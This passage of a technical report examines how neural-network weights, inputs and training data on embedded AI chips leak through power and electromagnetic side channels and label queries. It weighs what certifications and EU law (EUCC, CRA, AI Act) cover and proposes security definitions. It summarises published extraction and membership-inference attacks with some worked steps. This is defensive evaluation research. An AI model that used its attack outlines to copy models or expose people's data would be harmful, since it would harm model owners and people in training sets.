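| Running total and the layer's results | Part of a plain sum | None documented |

The encryption keeps an attacker from reading the weights directly from the flash chip. Without it, the device's owner could easily copy the model without any side-channel analysis. But the attacks described in earlier sections measure the microcontroller while it multiplies with the decrypted weights.

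The certified protection can still cover the key. The program has to give the accelerator the key before an inference, so the product has to store it. If the developer stores the key in an encrypted boot image, the protected AES engine decrypts that image, and the evaluation covers that engine. But encrypting the boot image is optional, and a key in an unencrypted image can be read from the same flash as the weights.

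The multipliers would probably be difficult to attack because this accelerator performs about 300 multiplications at once. Brosch and colleagues' attack on total power failed against just eight parallel units. A local probe might still isolate a few multipliers.

The weight cipher may be an easier target. An attacker can read the encrypted weights from the flash, which gives them the known cipher input that CPA needs. Each inference decrypts the weights again, and recovering one key reveals all the weights.

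If the cipher leaks as clearly as an unprotected AES, the catalogue's ChipWhisperer example suggests a score of about 17. Level 3 includes attacks up to 20 points, so the chip would fail if the cipher were in the TOE. The company's procedure does not tie the key to one chip, so a manufacturer could load the same key and encrypted file into every product. The key would then be a class secret, and the attack would score 11, with 9 points for identification and 2 for the equipment needed to use the key.

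This is an estimate, and someone would still have to demonstrate the attack. The maker could replace the estimate with a measurement by giving a laboratory a board that runs the cipher with known keys. Customers can do the same, because the encryption software lets them choose both the key and the weights.

If the model fits in the chip's 4.2 megabytes of internal memory, the manufacturer could instead store it in external flash under ordinary AES and decrypt it at start-up with the protected engine. The accelerator could then encrypt the weights again with a random session key and keep them in internal memory. An attacker could no longer read the weight cipher's input from the flash, and recovering a session key would reveal nothing about the stored file. The weights would still be unencrypted in the multipliers, and briefly in memory at start-up.

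### PSOC Edge and its secure enclave

PSOC Edge E8x is a family of microcontrollers from the German chip maker Infineon. Infineon (2024) announced the family in April 2024 as the first designed to meet the requirements of PSA level 4. The chips have two main processor cores, one paired with Arm's Ethos-U55 neural accelerator and the other with Infineon's own low-power accelerator, NNLite. A secure enclave, isolated in hardware from the rest of the chip, handles secure boot, key storage and cryptography.

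The certificate followed 19 months later, on 8 November 2025, according to PSA Certified's *Infineon Edge Protect Secure Enclave Certificates* (2025), which lists SGS Brightsight as the laboratory. The Infineon Edge Protect Secure Enclave is certified at level 4 iSE/SE, a version of level 4 for secure enclaves and similar components. The description lists key storage, secure boot, tamper detection and protection against side-channel and fault attacks. It also describes the enclave as "lockstep", meaning that two processors run the same instructions and compare their results to detect errors.

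The certificate identifies the silicon as 0xED91, family 0x0115, revision B1, and does not mention PSOC Edge. The PSOC Edge chips very likely contain the enclave, given its name and Infineon's announcement that it would seek level 4 through an enclave present in every E8x device. I can't confirm which models and revisions the certificate covers, so a buyer should ask Infineon whether the exact part has these identification numbers.

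The accelerators almost certainly lie outside the certified product. Infineon pairs them with the main processor cores, and the enclave is isolated from those cores. The certificate's description does not mention neural networks.

Level 4 is demanding for key protection. The enclave has to resist attacks scoring up to 24 points, including the catalogue's example of a month-long attack on a hardened AES, so it could protect the key to an encrypted model well. However, the certificate no longer covers the weights once the enclave has decrypted them and released them to an accelerator.

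### Advertising and certificates

When PSA Certified launched level 4 iSE/SE, it announced that the new level offers protection "that can secure valuable AI models". This is true of a stored model if its security depends on a key in the enclave, but the public documents don't support the claim for a model in use.

Infineon's headline has a similar problem, because it refers to microcontrollers designed to meet level 4, while the certificate covers one block inside a chip. The STM32N6 certificate's own web page contains marketing. Its description has more words about the accelerator, camera interface and graphics than about security, so a hurried buyer could conclude that Riscure had tested those features too.

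On 27 July 2026, STMicroelectronics received a level 3 certificate for its larger STM32MP2 processors, covering the STM32MP21, MP23 and MP25 ranges. PSA Certified (2026) lists the certificate with Keysight Riscure as the laboratory. The description mentions "advanced edge AI capabilities" but does not name an accelerator.

| Family | What the publicity emphasises | What the certificate identifies |
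|---|---|---|
| STM32N6 | An accelerator with 600 billion operations per second | Hardware 2.0 and boot ROM 5.1, under a root-of-trust component profile |
| PSOC Edge | Microcontrollers designed for level 4, with two accelerators | A secure enclave, revision B1 |
| STM32MP2 | Advanced edge AI | Three processor ranges, by hardware version |

The certification schemes are meant to evaluate keys and secure boot, and none of these certificates is misleading about either. A buyer who wants to protect a model should also ask the maker for the security target, to see whether it includes the accelerator, and for any leakage measurements made while the accelerator was running a network.

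## European law and other schemes: what must be certified, and whether a model is covered

STMicroelectronics and Infineon sought certification voluntarily, and each chose the scheme, the level and the part of the chip to evaluate. European law is gradually narrowing that choice. Three sets of rules matter for a device that runs a neural network. EUCC is a certification scheme built on Common Criteria. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. The AI Act adds requirements for uses of AI it classes as high-risk.

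### EUCC, the European version of Common Criteria

EUCC took effect in February 2025 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which builds on the SOG-IS agreement. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. The scheme doesn't allow self-assessment, so a laboratory has to evaluate every product. Certificates normally last no more than five years.

The two assurance levels are "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. In the illustrative scoring earlier, an unprotected network scored 22 points, enough for AVA_VAN.3. If a laboratory accepted that score and did not treat the model as a master key, a chip with no protection for its weights could carry a "high" label. The label must also show the AVA_VAN level, which gives buyers more information.

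Only some products can be evaluated at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. A product usually qualifies by belonging to a technical domain, a group of similar products that laboratories evaluate with shared methods. One domain covers smart cards and similar devices, including integrated circuits, and the other covers equipment in a protective casing, such as payment terminals. A masked accelerator could plausibly belong to the smart-card domain, because its security depends on purpose-built hardware. The laboratory would then score attacks with the smart-card points.

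A vendor outside both domains needs a protection profile from an official list or, in exceptional cases, a method approved by the national authority. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which updated the scheme, lists only two such profiles, both for electronic-signature equipment. Its longer list of recommended profiles covers passports, tachographs, payment terminals and secure subsystems inside larger chips, but not neural networks or accelerators.

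The update also requires ENISA to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate in English, so a buyer can check whether the TOE includes the accelerator without signing a non-disclosure agreement. This rule doesn't apply to SESIP or PSA certificates. EUCC certificate holders must also promise to advertise a product as certified only within the certificate's scope, so a company with a certificate for a secure enclave could not present the whole microcontroller as certified.

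Retraining a model may not require a new evaluation. Under EUCC, the certification body can handle minor changes through maintenance, but major changes may weaken the assurance and require a new evaluation. If the TOE includes the weights, the vendor would have to argue that the old leakage measurements still apply, which is easier for a masked circuit that treats all weights alike than for an unprotected one.

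Composite evaluation might suit neural networks better. Smart-card makers use it to certify a chip first and then a card application that relies on the chip. An accelerator vendor could similarly certify the multipliers, and a camera maker could then have its network evaluated running on them. The laboratory that tested the accelerator would have to share the relevant results with the one testing the network.

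### The product classes of the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) requires some form of assessment, which the manufacturer can often carry out. A product's class depends on its core functionality. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the important and critical classes, and the CRA sets the assessment for each.

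| Class | Chips in the class | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Chips outside the categories below | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, custom chips (ASICs) and FPGAs with security-related functions | The manufacturer if it fully applies a suitable European standard or certification scheme, otherwise a third party |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers designed for AVA_VAN.2 or AVA_VAN.3 | A third party |
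| Critical | Smart cards and secure elements designed for at least AVA_VAN.4 | A third party, or a certification scheme if the Commission makes a certificate compulsory |

A secure element is a protected chip, or part of a larger chip, that typically stores keys and performs cryptography. A suitable standard here means a harmonised one, which the Commission has listed as a way to meet the law. According to the law firm CMS, the default class covers the vast majority of products.

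No category names neural accelerators. When the accelerator is part of a microcontroller, the microcontroller's core functionality determines the class. The STM32N6 would fall into class I because of functions such as secure boot. It might instead belong in class II, since its PSA level has the same point threshold as AVA_VAN.3, but the accelerator doesn't affect the class in either case.

A separate accelerator chip is closest to the ASIC category, which covers circuits custom-designed for a specific function. To fall in this category, the chip must also have security functions meant to protect something beyond itself, such as other products or a network. A cipher that protects only the accelerator's own weights might not qualify, in which case the chip would be a default product.

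Adding tamper resistance would not move a separate accelerator into class II, because that class includes only microprocessors and microcontrollers. A vendor could mask every multiplier and still do its own assessment of the chip, provided it applied a suitable standard in full.

A finished device does not automatically take on the class of its chips. The Commission's example is a smartphone, which contains an operating system and often a password manager but generally belongs to neither category. A camera with a class II microcontroller can be a default product, but its maker must still consider the microcontroller's security when assessing the camera.

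An EUCC certificate can help a manufacturer show compliance, but only for what it covers. In a webinar, the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC (2025) warned that a TOE may be smaller than the product to which the CRA applies, and advised filling such gaps with a new or updated security target or protection profile. For an AI camera, the gap could include the accelerator and the model.

### Physical attacks in the draft chip standards

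The standards for these classes will largely determine how much physical testing a chip receives. For class I microcontrollers, BSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* describes an early scope that requires resistance to network and software attacks but not to physical tampering. If the final standard keeps that scope, a maker could follow it without measuring power draw. A related draft, ISS's *prEN 50767* (2026), covers ASICs and FPGAs and would be the closest standard for a separate accelerator.

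The draft for class II, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), covers both physical and software attacks. Its public comment period ended in April 2026, and publication is planned for February 2027. Assessors choose relevant attacks from existing catalogues, can add others for particular uses, and rate them by attack potential. A chip fails if an attack within its level defeats any requirement that applies to it.

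The draft's definitions could bring a model within its scope. The draft defines user data as data that belongs to a user of the chip, and users include companies that build devices with it. A camera maker's model weights fit that definition, and disclosure of user data is one of the incidents the draft is meant to prevent. The draft also addresses "untrusted end-users", who legitimately use a device but may attack it. This description fits a smart camera owner who wants to copy the camera's model.

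But most of the draft's requirements concern security functions, such as secure storage, cryptography and isolation, and running a neural network is not a security function. An assessor could reasonably test only whether the chip stores the weights securely. A model supplied by the chip maker would be even harder to include, because the draft's scope excludes protecting the chip maker's intellectual property from device makers.

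Secure elements will face tougher tests. The draft described by iTeh Standards uses Common Criteria and EUCC's smart-card documents, so laboratories would apply their usual power-analysis methods. A neural network would benefit only if it ran inside the secure element or depended on a key stored there.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must also address threats specific to AI, including poisoned training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

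The act does not define confidentiality attacks, but the ordinary meaning of the term would cover stealing weights through power analysis and reconstructing a user's image from electromagnetic signals. The words "where appropriate" leave room to decide that such attacks are unlikely, for instance because the device sits in a locked cabinet.

Protecting the weights helps defend against the attacks on outputs and performance that Article 15 mainly addresses, because an attacker with an accurate copy of the model can take as long as needed to search for inputs that fool the original. A maker could also argue that stealing weights does not change how the system behaves, but this argument is weak for the same reason.

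A maker can use CRA compliance to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The product and the maker's processes must meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity, a statement signed by the maker, must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that CRA compliance counts only as far as the declaration covers Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. If the maker never considered model theft, the CRA declaration is a poor basis for claiming that the system resists confidentiality attacks.

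The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act itself, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. Jones Day (2026) gives the CRA dates.

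| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other CRA duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under existing safety laws |

European standards bodies are also preparing a standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, to support Article 15. The text is not final, so makers cannot yet know whether it will require or exclude physical leakage tests. A general instruction to consider model extraction would not make results comparable, because an attacker can extract a model by sending queries as well as through physical leakage. To be useful for embedded devices, the standard would have to specify whether the attacker can touch the chip, which secret to test, and how many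 traces to record.

### A camera that rates warehouse workers

Suppose a company sells warehouses a camera with a neural network on its microcontroller. The network monitors employees as they pack boxes and rates their performance. The AI Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers as a high-risk use.

EUCC is voluntary, so the camera maker does not have to apply for a certificate. The CRA puts home security cameras in class I, but that category covers only products that protect consumers where they live. The warehouse camera fits no other category, so it is a default product and its maker can assess it. The AI Act also lets makers of worker-monitoring systems do their own conformity assessment. No outside laboratory therefore has to examine the camera before it goes on sale.

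The maker still has to produce a substantial file. The table lists the main documents.

| Document | Law | Place for leakage measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk assessment | CRA | Explains whether leakage matters and needs testing |
| Technical documentation with test reports | Both, in a single set | Contains the results if the maker runs a test |
| Risk management records | AI Act | Can link a leak to harm, such as exposure of workers' images |
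| Quality management documents | AI Act | Can include a procedure for leakage tests |
| List of software components | CRA | None |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | CRA | Tells researchers where to report a leak |
| Instructions for users | Both | Can warn customers to restrict physical access |
| Plan for monitoring the product after sale | AI Act | Can cover newly published attacks |
| EU declaration of conformity | Both | None, but it relies on the technical file |
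| Registration in the EU database | AI Act | None |

Neither law explicitly requires traces recorded during inference. Both require evidence that the maker has dealt with the relevant risks, and the maker has to explain in the CRA risk assessment how it tested its solutions. A maker that lists physical probing as a realistic threat would find it difficult to justify having no measurements. Measurements may be unnecessary if the maker assumes that nobody can reach the camera, but people can often reach warehouse cameras with a ladder.

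The CRA gives the maker a stronger reason to test for leakage of inputs than of weights. Its essential requirements include protecting the confidentiality of data that the product stores, transmits or processes, and the images show identifiable workers. An attacker who recovered those images with a probe would harm people the law aims to protect. A t-test that compares a fixed image with random ones would test for this leakage directly.

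The weights are also data that the camera processes, so the same requirement could apply to them. But the risk assessment mainly concerns the product's security for its users, and the most likely thief is the warehouse company that bought the camera. Losing the model hurts the maker's business more than the customer. A maker who wants protection against its own customers should treat this protection as a commercial requirement and test for it, even if an authority would not require it.

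The reporting rules reflect a similar priority. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability when they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. If a visitor extracts a model from a warehouse's camera, the maker may have to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of it. If the warehouse company extracts the model from its own camera, the duty probably doesn't apply, because the owner has given permission. The maker could still sue the company for theft of trade secrets.

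The AI Act duties for this camera begin nine days before most CRA duties. A maker that launches the camera during those nine days should be ready to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act without relying on a CRA declaration.

Small changes to the product would change how it must be assessed. A version sold for home security would fall into class I, and the company would need a third-party assessment unless it applied a suitable standard in full. If the camera searched for faces on a watch list, it would come under the AI Act's rules for remote biometric identification. The company would need an assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government, unless it applied harmonised standards or common specifications from the Commission.

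Selling the software separately can also create several products. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under Commission guidance published on 27 July 2026, software variants with different components, configurations or functions count as distinct products. A company that offers the same camera software with a small network and a large one may therefore have two products to assess. The two networks could leak differently, so a test of the small one would not necessarily be valid for the large one.

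### Schemes outside Europe

In the United States, an AI chip's encryption block can be validated under FIPS 140-3, but any side-channel tests in that validation concern keys, not model weights. Under Common Criteria, the US system of exact conformance makes it difficult for a vendor to add a claim about weights.

China's test standard for cryptographic chips, GM/T 0008, includes timing, power and electromagnetic side-channel analysis. A neural network accelerator would probably come under it only because of its cipher or key storage, and a pass would not show that the weights are protected from leaking through its multipliers.

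The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme called S.A.F.E., in which independent companies examine the firmware of devices that may include AI accelerators. A review can find a debug command that exposes the weights or an update that the device accepts without a valid signature. Reading firmware cannot show how much the power draw depends on the weights, so a customer worried about physical access should ask whether the reviewers also measured the chip while it was running.

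## What "secure" could mean for a model on a device

Laws and certification schemes mostly leave vendors to decide what a device must keep secret about its neural network. The protected networks and certified chips described so far rest on three ideas of what makes a model secure, and a fourth comes from cryptography.

### No detectable leakage up to N traces

Under TVLA, a chip counts as secure if a test with N traces finds no dependence on the data. The great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict the attack. If a chip's traces had exactly the same distribution whatever the weights and inputs were, no analysis of them, including any not yet invented, could recover a weight or an image.

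A laboratory can only check an approximation of this, using one statistic under one set of conditions. ModuloNET passed when cool, but a rebuilt version leaked when heated. Two tests also disagreed about the same shuffled network.

The choice of N is another weakness. A smart camera that processes 30 frames per second runs 2.6 million inferences a day, so an attacker with fast enough equipment could collect more than BoMaNet's 2 million traces in less than a day of normal use. The definition would be more meaningful if N were based on how the product is used, for instance on the number of inferences the device runs before its maker replaces the model.

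### No attack below a given cost

An owner mostly wants to know whether stealing the model is harder than training a new one, and an attack rating comes closest to answering that. It also lets a buyer compare chips with different protections. But the laboratory needs a criterion for a successful attack. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) lists a stricter goal, functional equivalence, alongside the accuracy and fidelity described at the start. The table gives all three for an original model f and a copy g, and the last row adds exact recovery, a criterion borrowed from cryptographic keys.

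| Criterion | What the thief needs |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | g(x) is the correct answer as often as possible |
| Fidelity | g(x) is the same answer as f(x), right or wrong, as often as possible |
| Functional equivalence | The outputs of f and g differ by at most ε, except on a fraction δ of inputs |
| Exact recovery | g has the same weights as f |

The first two criteria can give different results for the same theft. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) copied a classifier of small colour photographs. The copy was right on 84.4 percent of test images and the original on 84.3 percent, but the two agreed on only 83.8 percent. A competitor who wanted a working product would have lost no accuracy by using the copy.

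Exact recovery of the weights is too strict a criterion for a successful theft. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2 and −1, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. Doubling the neuron's weights to 4 and −2 and halving the 3 to 1.5 leaves every answer unchanged, because ReLU keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output doubles and the halved multiplier cancels the change. A thief with the second set of weights has a copy that gives the same answers as the original, but the vendor could still truthfully claim that nobody had recovered the weights.

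Rounding causes a similar problem. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If a running total is 8, adding a product of 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8. An attacker cannot tell the two products apart from that total, but their difference doesn't affect the total either. A laboratory that insisted on exact weights could therefore record an attack as failed even though the attacker had a working model.

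The depth of the test network also matters. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the number of traces needed for a working copy grew exponentially with the number of layers and depended little on the number of weights. At least for this family of attacks, a rating measured on a shallow network would therefore understate the security of a deeper one, while one measured on a deep network could greatly overstate the security of a shallow one.

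### Weights encrypted in storage and transfer

Encrypting a model's weights adds little overhead and stops the simplest theft, which is copying them straight from flash memory. The owner then has to protect one key instead of millions of weights, and laboratories already know how to certify the protection of a key.

However, the definition sets no requirements for inference, when the chip works with decrypted weights, or for protecting users' images. The public documents for the STM32N6 and PSOC Edge certificates show no tests of inference.

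### No more than the answers reveal

The fourth definition requires only that the device's physical signals reveal nothing beyond what its answers already reveal, since even a device with perfect hardware has to answer its user.

Cryptographers express such a requirement with a simulator, a program that receives the inputs and the answers but not the weights. The device is secure if the simulator can produce artificial traces that nobody can distinguish from real ones:

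$$(\text{inputs},\ \text{answers},\ \text{real traces}) \approx (\text{inputs},\ \text{answers},\ \text{simulated traces})$$

An attacker could then run the simulator instead of measuring the device, so an attacker who has the answers learns nothing more from the measurements. This guarantee holds for every statistic and every way of analysing the traces, and it doesn't require agreement on what counts as a stolen model.

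The vendor still has to decide what else the simulator receives. If it receives the architecture, the architecture counts as public. If it does not, the running time must not depend on the number of layers, so a small network would have to take as long as the largest one the device supports. If the vendor wants to protect a patient's scan from a technician with a probe, the simulator must work without the scan and receive only the network's answer.

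A laboratory cannot test this definition completely, but it can look for violations. Two networks that always give the same answers should produce indistinguishable traces. The test described earlier is one such check, comparing traces recorded with a fixed order of hidden neurons to traces recorded with a random order. If it finds a difference, the hardware reveals something that the answers do not.

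### Copying a network with labels and a probe

Coqueret and colleagues showed that a probe can be useful even if its electromagnetic traces reveal only one bit about each neuron, namely whether ReLU passed its value on or returned zero. The attacker knows the architecture, but the only output they see is the final label, such as "cat", and they have no training data or second device to practise on.

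The attacker first records traces for random inputs and lets a clustering algorithm sort them into two groups, one for neurons that are on and one for neurons that are off. The next step is to find inputs at which a neuron switches, because its weighted sum is zero there. Take a neuron with two inputs, x and y, and the sum 2x − 3y + 1. With y held at 1, the neuron is off at x = 0 and on at x = 2, and repeatedly halving the interval leads to x = 1. With y held at 3, the same search leads to x = 4. Only one straight line passes through both points, and its equation is

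$$2x - 3y + 1 = 0$$

This gives the weights and the bias up to a common factor. A positive factor is harmless, as in the doubled neuron example, and the attacker determines the sign in a further step. The attacker then repeats the process layer by layer, using the outputs of each layer as the inputs of the next. The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker trains a replacement on the observed labels.

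The targets included networks on a 32-bit microcontroller. A copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters matched the original on 93.2 percent of inputs, and a copy of a shortened version of MobileNet, a common image classifier, matched on 88.4 percent. Images altered to fool the copies also fooled the originals more than 95 percent of the time.

Coqueret and colleagues' on-or-off detection worked on a ReLU written to run in constant time, so hiding the running time is not enough to stop this attack. An evaluator who tried only CPA would miss it. But most of the team did the work at Thales's security evaluation laboratory in Toulouse, so at least one such laboratory knows how to carry out the attack.

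### Copying a network with labels alone

If the whole network were that single neuron and the device answered "yes" whenever the sum was positive, the answer would be the same bit that the probe detects. The attacker could then run the same search without any equipment, even if the hardware leaked nothing.

In a deeper network, the labels reveal information about hidden neurons only indirectly. The boundary between inputs labelled "cat" and inputs labelled "dog" consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a hidden neuron switches on or off. An attacker can find those bends by asking for the labels of many nearby inputs.

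Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace the progress of such attacks in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. The influential 2020 attack used the network's raw scores and needed exponential computation to guess the signs of the weights. In 2025, researchers presented a method that needs only labels and whose computation grows polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the network's size. Chen and colleagues used labels to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits, with about 2.1 billion queries in 12.65 hours.

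*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels without inside information. The networks had 784 inputs, ten outputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, with about 14,000 weights in all. Extraction took 5.3 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. After scaling, the hidden neurons' recovered weights matched the originals to within about 0.00001.

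The copies gave the same label as the originals for 98.5 to 100 percent of inputs, but these inputs were random noise instead of pictures. The attack also left out neurons that were active for at most 1 percent of noise inputs. Such neurons could matter more for real pictures, so the copies might match the originals less often on real pictures.

This attack does not yet apply to most embedded devices. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as inputs, and that the network computes with high precision. A camera typically delivers 8-bit pixels to a network that uses 8-bit integers. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three researchers, also showed that one neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack, and that finding an input that switches such a neuron off becomes exponentially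 harder in deeper networks.

Speed is the simplest obstacle. At 30 frames per second, 5.3 billion queries take 5.6 years and 106 billion take 112 years. If the attacker could feed data directly into a chip that answered 10,000 times per second, the 5.3 billion queries would take six days. Limiting the number of inferences per second would slow down both this attack and the recording of traces.

Researchers are working to remove some of these conditions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address attackers who do not know the architecture. Rounding the output scores offers little protection, because attackers can compensate by comparing inputs that lie further apart, according to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic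 Model Extraction* (2026). The same paper presents an attack on TraintoDefend, a defence that gives some neurons similar weights during training and that researchers had thought effective.

A rough copy is much easier to make. Huckelberry and colleagues imitated a camera sensor to feed 50,000 images into a microcontroller, read each label from an output pin, and used the labels to adapt a network that already recognised other images. They estimate that the queries take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board and the network. Fidelity was between 79 and 84 percent for the two networks they tried. Photographs altered using a copy reduced the original classifier's accuracy from 85.3 to 38 percent.

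This attacker had a large advantage, because the 50,000 images came from the original network's training set. Someone with those images and their correct labels could have trained a similar network without stealing anything. A company with private training data is better protected, although a thief may be able to collect comparable pictures. Using 8-bit weights made almost no difference to fidelity. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) similarly warns against treating reduced precision as a defence for language models on devices.

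If someone proficient can prepare the attack within a week using standard equipment, identification scores 5 points on the smart-card scale, and repeating the attack within a day scores 7. The total of 12 is below the 16 points needed for any rating. If a certification body counted such a rough copy as theft, every chip that answers queries this way would therefore fail, even one with flawless masking. If the body instead required 98 percent fidelity on real images, this attack would no longer count, and leakage from the hardware would again affect the result.

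The fourth definition has the same limit. Even if a device reveals only its answers, an attacker can still copy the model if those answers are enough to reconstruct it. The maker then has to change what the device answers and how often. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list defences that include monitoring queries, adding noise to the outputs and restricting access, and they stress that protection tends to make a model less useful. Some devices also have to reveal their answers to work, such as a doorbell that rings when it recognises a visitor.

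Protecting the hardware is still worthwhile. Coqueret and colleagues used a probe to copy a network with about 120 times as many parameters as the networks Ito and colleagues extracted from labels, although the copy was less exact. For networks of that size, an attacker can currently learn much more from a leaking chip than from the labels.

### The people in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a record was in a model's training data. A patient may care much more about this than about whether someone copies the hospital's model. If the hospital trained the network only on people with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that her record was used also learns her diagnosis. The attack usually works because networks tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they were trained on.

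Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, carried out such an attack using only power traces. The attacker can feed the candidate image into the device and knows the image's correct class, but can't see the device's output. The attacker also knows the architecture and has similar images and an identical chip.

They first trained four shadow models, which stand in for the target and whose training data the attacker knows. They ran each one on 2,000 images from its training set and 2,000 others, producing 16,000 traces, each the average of five measurements. They trained a classifier to distinguish traces of training images from traces of other images, then applied it to traces from the target network, which they had trained on 2,000 different images.

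The table shows the results for fully connected networks on a 32-bit microcontroller. Each score is the probability that an attack ranks a random training image above a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The "Right or wrong" column is calculated from the two accuracies, for an attacker who knows only whether the network's answer was correct.

| Images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Right or wrong | Attack using labels | Attack using power | Attack using all class probabilities |
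|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 92.2% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Clothing | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| CINIC-10 photographs | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The score of 0.91 comes from a network that was right on only 19 percent of new images, which no company would sell. Anyone who can tell whether the network's answer was right can get most of that score. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified images, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.69. Training on more data also lowers the score. For the digits, it fell from 0.79 to 0.57 when the training set grew from 200 to 5,000 images.

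The attack is also less useful against one particular person than the scores suggest. When limited to wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-members, it identifies 20 percent of members for the CINIC-10 network and 1.4 percent for the digits network. If an attacker tested 1,000 people, ten of whom were in the training data, even the attack on the CINIC-10 network would correctly identify only about two members and wrongly flag about ten non-members.

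A leakage test that compares a fixed image with random ones would probably detect this leak on an unprotected chip. Membership can only show in a trace if the trace depends on the input, so the tester doesn't need to know which images were in the training data. But the test has to include the end of the inference, because Sanjaya and Mishra found the strongest signal where the chip picks the class with the highest score. A tester who followed the AES practice of ignoring the start and end of the trace would miss it. The model's owner could also use a t-test to compare traces from training images with traces from images held back from training.

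An evaluation that rates attacks by the resources they require would cover membership inference only if the security target listed the training data as an asset and set a success rate. The rate is needed because an attack that is right somewhat more often than chance has no obvious point at which it succeeds. Encrypting the weights would not stop the power attack, though it does make it harder to copy the model and calculate class probabilities on another computer.

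Under the fourth definition, the verdict depends on what the device shows. If it shows no answer, the power attack is a clear violation. If it shows labels, the results for digits and clothing still suggest a violation, because power revealed more than the best label attack in the experiment. But a device that shows every class probability could meet the definition and still expose its training data with a score of 0.94. The owner could help the people whose records are in that data only by training the network differently or making the device's answers less detailed.

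### What each definition covers

The table shows how far each definition protects the four assets if a device meets it.

| Definition | Weights | Architecture | Users' inputs | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detectable leakage up to N traces | Partly, and better if the test also varies the weights | No, because it is the same in both groups | Yes, for the statistic, conditions and N tested | Partly, if the input test includes the end of the inference |
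| No attack below a given cost | Yes, once the security target defines a stolen model | Only if listed as an asset | Only if listed as an asset | Only if listed, with a success rate |
| Weights encrypted in storage and transfer | Yes, except during inference | Only if the maker also encrypts the program that describes the layers | No | Only against attacks that need a copy of the weights |
| No more than the answers reveal | Yes, except for what queries give away | Only if the simulator does not receive it | Yes, if the simulator receives only the answer | Yes, except for what the answers give away |
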